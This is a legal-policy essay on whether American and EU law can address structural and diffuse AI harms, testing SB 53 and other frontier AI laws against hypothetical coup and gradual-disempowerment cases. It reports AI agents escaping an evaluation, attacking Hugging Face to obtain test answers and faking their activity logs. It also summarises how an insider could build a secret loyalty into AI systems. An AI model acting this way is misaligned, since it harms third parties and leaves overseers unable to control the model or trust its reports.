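# Legal limits on laws against structural and diffuse AI harms

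## What structural and diffuse AI harms are, and how courts review a law

Structural harm from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from how the technology changes incentives, markets or institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Diffuse harm reaches many people through many small causes, so no single event or actor accounts for it. Researchers who study the long-run risks of AI worry about two forms in particular. The first is power concentration, in which a few people, firms or officials gain control that others can no longer check. The second is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation these depended on.

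Legislators have mostly targeted harms other than structural and diffuse ones. Frontier AI laws, such as California's SB 53, place duties on developers of the most capable general models. In the American laws, most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which is defined in terms of large losses of life or property. Such a law might leave out structural harm because courts would strike down anything broader, or because its drafters stopped short of what courts would accept. Determining which is true requires a basic understanding of both the harms and judicial review.

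### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people who wrote about AI risk usually sorted it into misuse, such as faking a voice for a phishing call, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories pick out only the last step in a chain of causes, and so draw policy towards that step, with guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits. Their example from before AI is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent but disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

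They distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking whether changing one agent would reduce the risk. An ordinary misuse or accident becomes much less likely if the malicious user has a different motive or the engineer takes more care. When a risk is structural, changing any one agent leaves it about as high as before. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than whatever set off the snow. Their economic examples include monopoly, if AI rewards scale and so favours big companies, and lost jobs, if AI makes it more attractive to replace labour with capital.

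Incentives can also cause what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. So structural harm overlaps with the two categories it was meant to supplement. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that if "structural" means only that structural causes are especially important, the category has vague boundaries. This is a problem for legislators, because US courts void a law that gives no fair notice of what it forbids (the vagueness doctrine).

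Diffuseness is a separate property. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of severe AI risks, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. It places much of the management of this risk downstream of AI development, in how society absorbs AI and whether people can still meet their needs. Frontier AI laws regulate developers, so they may not cover such a harm, even if they define "risk" broadly.

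### Two mechanisms and two test cases

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could concentrate power. Anyone who has seized power has needed soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, leak or resign. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work. The report describes a leader who openly builds an AI workforce loyal to one person, an insider who builds a secret loyalty into systems that others (perhaps an army) then adopt, and a small group that keeps the strongest capabilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking for itself. All three scenarios assume AI that is good enough to replace the staff and that obeys. A system trained to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the check that human staff provide, so the report recommends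 that developers and governments adopt rules against AI loyalty to individuals.

People can be gradually disempowered without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep large social systems roughly in line with their interests in two ways: explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without them. According to the paper, the implicit influence is larger and harder to see. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so an economy that neglected human wants would lose both its workers and its customers. States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, who might refuse to fire. The paper uses countries that live on oil revenue as an example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Even harmful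 ideologies have needed living believers, which has limited the damage they could do.

If AI does the work, people lose their implicit influence, and their explicit influence weakens too. Competition drives the change because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Changes in one system also can't reliably fix the problem in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They also distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but no longer matter to major decisions, from one in which people can no longer secure land, energy or food.

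The step from today's chatbots to that world is the least certain part. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real chatbot use, proposes an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what human-only teams would have valued, important work will drift away from those values too.

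Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes matters worse, as does the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in her account of AI harms that accumulate until society collapses. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real ones mobilise and fight, and sometimes reverse course. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that opposition has to pass through governments and public opinion, and that the companies that gain from automation will be spending money to influence both. Legislation is one kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing, so how much of it courts will allow matters to this dispute.

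Two invented cases put the mechanisms in a form that a drafter can work on.

- **Case A.** An official or the head of a company replaces the staff who could refuse orders with AI workers loyal to that person.
- **Case B.** Over ten years firms, agencies and media hand decisions to AI, each of them lawfully, until wages, votes and purchases carry little influence.

In Case A, an identifiable person carries out the takeover on a known date, and stopping that person would prevent that takeover, so by the counterfactual above it looks partly like misuse. It is also structural because the people who could have refused have left the institution, and whoever next holds the post inherits the machinery. Case B is both structural and diffuse. Removing any single firm would not change the outcome. There may be no day on which anyone could have sued, and perhaps no agreed point at which the harm has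 occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "permanent disempowerment" for a loss of influence that people have no realistic means of reversing, and allows that formal authority could outlast real influence, with elections still taking place. The same paper grants that deciding which forms of influence matter is a value judgment. In a statute, the legislature must make that judgment in words a judge can apply.

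### How a court reviews a statute

Federal courts in the United States review a law only after someone it affects sues. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is unconstitutional when applied to their own conduct. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff attacks the whole statute. *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes facial challenges as harder to win. The plaintiff must ordinarily show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances, or that it lacks any plainly legitimate sweep. Free-speech cases allow an easier test, called overbreadth, which requires showing that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones.

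Florida and Texas restricted how social media companies moderate posts, and trade groups challenged both laws in their entirety. One appeals court blocked Florida's rules and another let Texas's stand. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out both judgments because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. The parties had argued about Facebook's News Feed, but the laws might also have applied to direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. A broad law with many plainly lawful uses is therefore hard to strike down in its entirety, but each company it covers can still bring its own case.

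Lawsuits take years, so challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law while the case runs. Judges consider whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm (harm that a later judgment could not repair) without the order, and whether the order would serve the public interest. A judge may refuse the order without deciding whether the law is constitutional. In 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch, Elon Musk's company xAI asked for emergency relief three days before the ban took effect. The judge denied that request, and on September 4 denied a preliminary injunction, chiefly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown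 irreparable harm. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that the state may fine companies in the meantime. xAI has appealed, and whether the ban violates the First Amendment remains undecided.

When a court reaches the merits of a free-speech claim, the outcome depends largely on how strictly it reviews the law. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) set out three levels of scrutiny.

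| Level | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The law targets protected speech because of what it communicates (a content-based law) | It is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest |
| Intermediate | The law is neutral about content, or burdens protected speech only incidentally | It advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than it needs to |
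| Rational basis | The law restricts only unprotected speech, such as fraud, or touches no fundamental right | Some conceivable set of facts would give it a rational basis |

The choice of test matters a great deal, as shown by the *Paxton* litigation, in which three courts applied three different tests to the same requirement. Texas required pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults. A district judge applied strict scrutiny, found that content filters on children's devices would be less restrictive, and blocked the law. The appeals court applied rational basis and lifted the block. The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, six to three. The majority added that strict scrutiny works only if almost no law survives it in practice. Its reasoning for the gentler test depended on the First Amendment protecting the material for adults but not for children,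 so a drafter working on AI cannot simply reuse that reasoning.

Court review is less predictable for laws about conduct. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that when a law mainly regulates something other than expression and burdens speech only incidentally, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational basis. This matters for cases A and B. A rule that reserves certain agency posts for human beings regulates staffing, while a rule about what a chatbot may tell voters very likely regulates speech and will face much stricter review.

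### Three lawmakers and three kinds of gap

The same provision can face different legal limits depending on who enacts it. A US state law must comply with the First Amendment and the vagueness doctrine, must not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce (the dormant commerce clause), and must give way where federal law displaces it (preemption). Congress is also bound by the First Amendment and the vagueness doctrine, but it can regulate interstate commerce directly and override state law. EU courts ask whether an article of the EU treaties authorises the law (its legal basis), whether the law respects the EU's charter of rights, and whether it goes no further than its aim requires.

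Any judgment about a gap in the law must therefore specify which legislature it concerns. A gap is forced if that legislature could not write any law that would cover the harm and survive in court. It is chosen if the legislature could cover the harm with a kind of rule that courts have already upheld. It is open if the answer depends on a legal question that no controlling court has decided.

Age checks on pornographic sites moved between these categories within a few years. Texas passed its law in 2023, and at least 21 other states passed similar ones before the Supreme Court had said which level of scrutiny applied. The gap was open for most legislatures, though by 2024 the question was settled for those under the appeals court that sided with Texas. The Supreme Court settled it nationally in June 2025, so a state without such a law now has a chosen gap. The gap in *Moody* is close to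 forced. The Supreme Court said that Texas could not justify its rules by wanting to correct the balance of opinion on private platforms' feeds, because no state may pursue that interest by interfering with private speech. Even that is uncertain, because Justice Alito, writing for three justices, called that part of the opinion non-binding, and Texas might still defend other parts of its law on other grounds.

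A gap in regulation is forced only if the law prohibits filling it, not if filling it is merely difficult or expensive. Strict scrutiny comes closest to blurring this distinction, because it leaves a government a theoretical chance of winning but little practical chance. An ordinary lawsuit only adds expense. Minnesota has had to defend its ban in court almost from the day it took effect, and a legislature with a small legal budget might reasonably decline to pass a similar one, but nobody has forbidden it to. Weak enforcement doesn't make a gap forced either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest practical obstacle to structural regulation within a country was regulators' lack of resources and competence, which a legislature can remedy with money.

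The same holds for the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest against gradual disempowerment, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Each one means giving up something valuable, so firms will look for ways around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. These are serious reasons for a legislature to hesitate, but they are not constitutional limits. When a state drops a human-oversight rule for fear of losing employers to its neighbours, the gap is chosen if courts have upheld such rules, and open if they have never ruled on them.

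## What the American frontier AI laws count as harm

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first American frontier AI law, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. The Act mainly requires developers to document how they manage severe risks, what their assessments found, and which serious incidents occurred. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" determines whether these duties cover structural or diffuse harms.

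### The California definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, sets out a definition with several requirements, all of which must hold at once. The risk has to be foreseeable and material. It has to come from something a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether developing, storing, using or deploying it. That activity must contribute materially to one of two results: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

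- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as property loss.

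A state lawyer could argue that "arising from a single incident" qualifies only the property loss, so that deaths could add up over many incidents. The Act's instruction that courts construe it liberally would support this argument. But a court would probably reject that reading, because the list of model conduct is attached to the same phrase and would then not apply to deaths at all.

The Act also imposes duties only on frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A bank, ministry or newspaper that only buys access to a model has no duties under the Act.

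### Running the two test cases through it

For Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers, suppose a state governor licenses a frontier model, gives copies of it the work that lawyers, clerks and police dispatchers used to do, and relies on them to stay in office after losing an election. The risk is foreseeable, since the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups describes a similar scenario. The developer's deployment of the model contributes materially to the takeover, because human staff might have refused to help. The takeover happens on a known date, so it can count as a single incident.

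If nobody is hurt and nothing is destroyed, however, the harm does not count, because voters' loss of the power to remove the governor is neither an injury nor a loss of property. Even a takeover that killed thousands of people could fall outside the definition because of how the AI workers behave. They are not helping with a weapon, and they are not evading their user's control, because they do exactly what the governor wants. They also do not lack human oversight as long as the governor directs them. Oddly, if a governor ordered the machines to crush the opposition and then stopped supervising them, their killings might fall within the definition, but if the governor supervised each killing, they would not.

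One version of Case A does meet every requirement. In it, an insider at the developer builds a secret loyalty into a system, an army adopts the system, and the insider's coup kills more than 50 people. The system evades the control of its user, the army, and a large developer would have to address that risk in its safety documents.

The federal government exclusion matters if the official in Case A works for the federal government. A seizure of power would presumably not be "lawful activity", but replacing the staff beforehand might be. The exclusion would then cover the months in which a developer could still decline to supply the system. The later discussion of state power covers why a state legislature would want to stay out of federal business.

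Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI, would have difficulty meeting almost every part of the definition. A developer could cite Jedlička's objection that societies resist such changes, and argue that the risk is too speculative to be foreseeable. Many suppliers would have contributed to the harm, and some of their models may have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Wages from jobs that no longer exist are not obviously lost property, and the Act expressly disregards falling share prices. Even if the handovers led to hunger and thousands of deaths, no single incident would have caused them, and no model would have done anything on the list.

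| Requirement | Case A: takeover with loyal AI workers | Case B: ten years of lawful handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Yes | Disputed |
| Material contribution by a frontier developer | Yes, if one supplied the AI workers | Doubtful, with many suppliers |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss | Only if the takeover is violent or destructive | No, unless people end up without necessities |
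| Single incident | Yes | No |
| Listed model conduct | No if the AI obeys its user; yes if it has a secret loyalty | No |
| Outside the federal exclusion | Not for lawful acts of federal officials | Not for federal agencies' share |

A legislature could bring a violent version of Case A within the definition by deleting only the list of model conduct. To cover a bloodless takeover, it would also have to add a new kind of harm, such as the loss of a legal check on an official. To cover Case B, it would have to remove the harm threshold, the single-incident requirement and the conduct list, because each excludes the case on its own. Even then, a state would have to show that one developer contributed materially to a shift across the whole economy, which may be the hardest part to prove.

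### What depends on the definition

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which the Act defines as the developer's protocols for managing catastrophic risk. In it, the developer must explain how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and handles risks from using its own models internally. A developer could add a chapter on preventing AI loyalty to individuals. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but it is unclear whether this would apply to a chapter on a subject outside the statutory definition.

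The Act's reporting requirements also mostly concern catastrophic risk. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The main exception is a short transparency report that every frontier developer must publish with a new model, listing details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. That report could reveal that a company is marketing a model as a replacement for civil servants, but the company would not have to assess the possible effects.

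Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a slow loss of human influence produces none of the four kinds of incident. Two kinds require death or bodily injury, caused either by tampering with or theft of model weights or by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

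The whistleblower chapter uses the same definition of catastrophic risk but substitutes "foundation model" for "frontier model", so it covers more models but no more kinds of harm. It protects employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they reasonably believe that their information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. If one of these employees found that colleagues were tuning a model to obey a single minister, the Act would protect her report only if she could connect the tuning to mass casualties, huge property losses or a breach of the Act's other duties. California's general whistleblower statute still protects employees who report violations of other laws, but tuning a model in this way may not violate any.

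These limits also affect what future legislators will know. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while the technology is still changing quickly. That evidence will be about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the Act does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

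A narrow definition leaves some room for local government. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That provision would not stop a Californian city from regulating the same companies over a structural harm, although other limits on city powers would still apply.

### How the wider harms dropped out

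SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the vetoed bill contained and the new law lacks: a full shutdown capability, safety protocols before training could begin, annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 1047 had far tougher duties and enforcement, but it covered much the same harms. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have made companies determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. It would have done little about Case B.

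After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, whose June 2025 final report considered structural harm. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the group named three types of risk: malicious use, failure, and systemic effects, including monopolistic markets and lost jobs. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature praised the group's principles but described catastrophic risks as coming from "malicious uses and malfunctions". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include systemic effects.

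The bill became narrower still in its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". Legislators added the exclusions for federal activity, public information and equity losses. They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because these changes came from legislative bargaining rather than a court ruling, they are evidence that the drafters chose the limits, but they don't show whether courts would have accepted wider wording. S. 2938, a federal evaluation bill, and the EU's AI Act both contain wider definitions.

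### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its causation test was stricter than SB 53's, requiring that the harm be a probable consequence of the developer's actions and that those actions be a substantial factor in it. New York then amended the Act to follow California. Illinois also followed California in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026.

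Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a law firm alert, calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. All three definitions require a single incident and the same kinds of model conduct, and exclude lawful federal activity. The laws also share thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Cases A and B therefore have the same outcome in each state. The states differ in what developers must do about the risks that qualify, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows.

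| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
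| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As of early December 2026, only the California law is in force.

The Illinois audits are the largest addition. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departures from the Act and examines whether the people responsible for compliance have real authority. An audit could catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but it cannot extend the framework to other harms, because the auditor checks compliance with duties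 that cover only catastrophic risk.

Two smaller provisions in Illinois are more relevant to structural harm. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large developer's annual disclosure statement must identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own it, and no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. Ownership is basic information for anyone worried about power concentration, and this duty does not depend on catastrophic risk. From 2029 the state's emergency management agency must also publish an annual report that includes recommended updates to the Act. These recommendations are not limited to the definitions of models and developers, so the agency could propose a wider definition of harm. However, Illinois restricts its cities more than California does, because SB 315 reserves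 the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to obtain the answers to the test. This was a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, so it matched two of the three kinds of conduct on California's list. But Hugging Face reported access to five customer datasets, far less harm than the 50 deaths or $1 billion that the definition requires. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

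The agents' conduct may have come closer to the fourth kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for evaluations applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, and a hacking test is not obviously one. But the deception would still have had to show materially increased catastrophic risk, so the same definition would apply.

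Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI, which opposed both bills, responded by asking California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require monitoring for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would close the gap that the attack exposed, but it would not cover structural harm, because it adds another type of discrete incident.

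On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance in its caption, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators after disclosing only 27 publicly. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of improper gains, and $2,500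 for each violation by each defendant. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Neither statute in the caption requires Bonta to prove a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a false statement about safety or a breach of the company's own framework. But Bonta would have to tie the statement or breach to catastrophic risk or to the framework, and OpenAI could defend a statement as reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could still matter in the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 does not displace the older laws, because its duties are cumulative with those under existing law.

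The nuisance claim is especially relevant to diffuse harm because public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, with no minimum number of deaths and no list of qualifying model behaviors. That is closer to Case B than anything in the frontier AI laws. But Bonta can point to a defendant, an attack and a date, while Case B has many defendants who each acted lawfully. A legislature that wanted to build on nuisance law would have to name the shared right that people lose when wages, votes and purchases stop mattering.

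## Defining the harm precisely enough: the vagueness doctrine

A statute that protects people's influence over the economy or the state, much as nuisance law protects a shared river, has to define that influence in words that a company can follow and a judge can apply. Courts enforce this requirement through the vagueness doctrine, which rests on the due process clauses of the US Constitution. They can strike down a vague law however good the legislature's reasons were, so a drafter has to settle the definition early.

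### The rule and its sliding scale

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard statement of the rule in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had received a $25 fine after a 1969 protest beside an Illinois high school, for breaking a city ordinance against wilfully making a noise or diversion next to a school in session that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its good order. The Court explained that a law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it forbids. It must also give police, judges and juries explicit standards, so that they don't make policy case by case according to their own views. The Court added that vague laws do extra damage when they affect free speech, because people who are unsure what the law forbids also avoid lawful speech.

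The Court upheld the noise ordinance, though it called the question close. The ordinance set no particular level of disturbance, but a court could judge the disturbance against an ordinary school day. A prosecutor had to show that the noise was incompatible with normal school activity, that it caused the disruption, and that the defendant acted wilfully. The Court contrasted this with a Cincinnati ordinance it had struck down a year earlier, which punished groups on the sidewalk for annoying passers-by. A statute can therefore leave the amount of harm open if everyone knows what normal functioning looks like, which is much easier to identify for a school lesson than for a democracy.

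How much clarity a law needs depends on what kind of law it is. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), a shop challenged a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and explained how the standard varies. Courts are more lenient with economic rules, because businesses plan ahead and can read the law or ask officials. They are also more lenient with civil penalties, because the consequences are less severe than those of a criminal conviction. A law is less likely to be found vague if it requires intent or knowledge, since someone who means to do what the law forbids has little reason to be surprised. Courts are strictest when a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech. When the Court struck down a gang-loitering ordinance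 in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), it stressed that the ordinance was a criminal law with no intent requirement, unlike the village's rule for shops.

Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these categories blunt, and a single AI law can easily fall into several of them. Civil fines on large companies are a reason for leniency, but if the companies' product is mostly text, a court may see a threat to speech and demand more precision. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court called the effect on constitutional rights perhaps the most important factor but gave no formula for weighing it against the others.

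### Risks that nobody can picture

In two recent cases, the Supreme Court struck down definitions based on risk as too vague. Federal law lengthens the sentence for illegal gun possession when the defendant has three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies, and one clause counted any crime that posed a "serious potential risk of physical injury" as violent. Judges applied the clause by imagining the ordinary version of the crime and estimating its danger, not by looking at what the defendant had done. After trying to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases, the justices struck it down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Court found no reliable way to decide what an ordinary burglary looks like (an occupied house at night, or an empty one by day?) or how much risk was enough. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), it struck down a similar clause, which the government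 had used to try to deport a permanent resident with two burglary convictions.

The *Johnson* majority said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. The clause failed because it applied a loose threshold to an imaginary event. A ban on creating "a serious risk of gradual disempowerment" would have the same defect. A developer would have to imagine how a society that adopted its product would ordinarily develop, perhaps over decades, and then guess how much lost influence was too much.

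The two decisions also somewhat weakened the protection that *Hoffman Estates* gives legislatures. That case required a business challenging an entire economic law to show that it was vague in all its applications, but the *Johnson* majority rejected the idea that a vague law stands merely because some conduct clearly violates it. In *Dimaya*, the government argued for a looser test because deportation is a civil matter, and five justices rejected that argument. One of them, Justice Gorsuch, doubted that civil laws in general deserve a looser test, given how severe civil penalties can now be.

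The closest recent parallel to a ban on diffuse harm is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which barred online services from using a child's personal information in ways that they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses, impose civil penalties and require some knowledge. The Act did all three, with penalties of up to $2,500 per child for negligence and $7,500 for intentional violations. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, still held that the ban was probably too vague.

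California gave clear examples of what the ban covered, such as using a child's data to connect them with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The judges replied that these were extreme cases, and that the Act gave no guidance about sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. Because the ban covered harm to "a child", a service with millions of young users might violate it because of one child's reaction. The knowledge requirement didn't make the ban clearer, since a company can know all the facts and still not know which of them count as harm.

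California also borrowed the "best interests of the child" standard from family law for other parts of the Act. The judges accepted that the standard works in custody cases, where a court has detailed evidence about one child, but the Act would have required companies to apply it in advance to every child who might use a service. A law that uses an established phrase such as "the public interest" to define a structural harm could face the same objection. However, the ruling is preliminary, and the judges quoted the stricter rule for speech without saying how much their decision depended on it. A similar law that affects speech less directly might therefore have a somewhat better chance of surviving.

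### Why the Sherman Act survived

Since 1890 the Sherman Act has forbidden one structural harm, monopoly, in very general words. It bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolise. Its survival is the best evidence that a legislature can put a structural harm in a statute, especially since similar economic laws failed. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Nash v. United States* (1913), but struck down three other economic laws in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921) and *Cline v. Frink Dairy* (1927). In *United States v. National Dairy Products* (1963) it upheld a ban that closely resembled one of those three.

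| Case | What the law banned | What a business had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nash* | Conspiracies to restrain trade or monopolise | Whether its conduct resembled what courts had already condemned | Upheld |
| *International Harvester* | Combinations selling above or below "real value" | The price in a market that did not exist | Struck down |
| *Cohen Grocery* | "Unjust or unreasonable" charges for necessaries | What a jury would think was fair | Struck down |
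| *Cline* | Combinations, unless needed for a "reasonable profit" | What a jury would think was a reasonable profit | Struck down |
| *National Dairy* | "Unreasonably low prices" meant to destroy competition | Whether it was selling below cost, and why | Upheld for sales below cost |

Two years before *Nash*, the Court had read the Sherman Act as covering only unreasonable restraints of trade. The defendants in *Nash* argued that guilt therefore depended on a matter of degree about which people could honestly differ. Justice Holmes answered that this is common in law. For example, someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the act was. The Court upheld the statute but overturned the convictions because of errors in the jury instructions.

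Holmes also wrote the opinion in *International Harvester*, where he reached the opposite result. Kentucky's courts had defined "real value" as the market value under fair competition and normal conditions. To obey, a maker of farm machinery would have had to calculate what farmers would have paid if the market had been different. Holmes wrote that this was "to exact gifts that mankind does not possess". He said that *Nash* concerned actual conditions, and that a large body of civil precedent made it fairly easy for a sensible business to avoid violating the Sherman Act.

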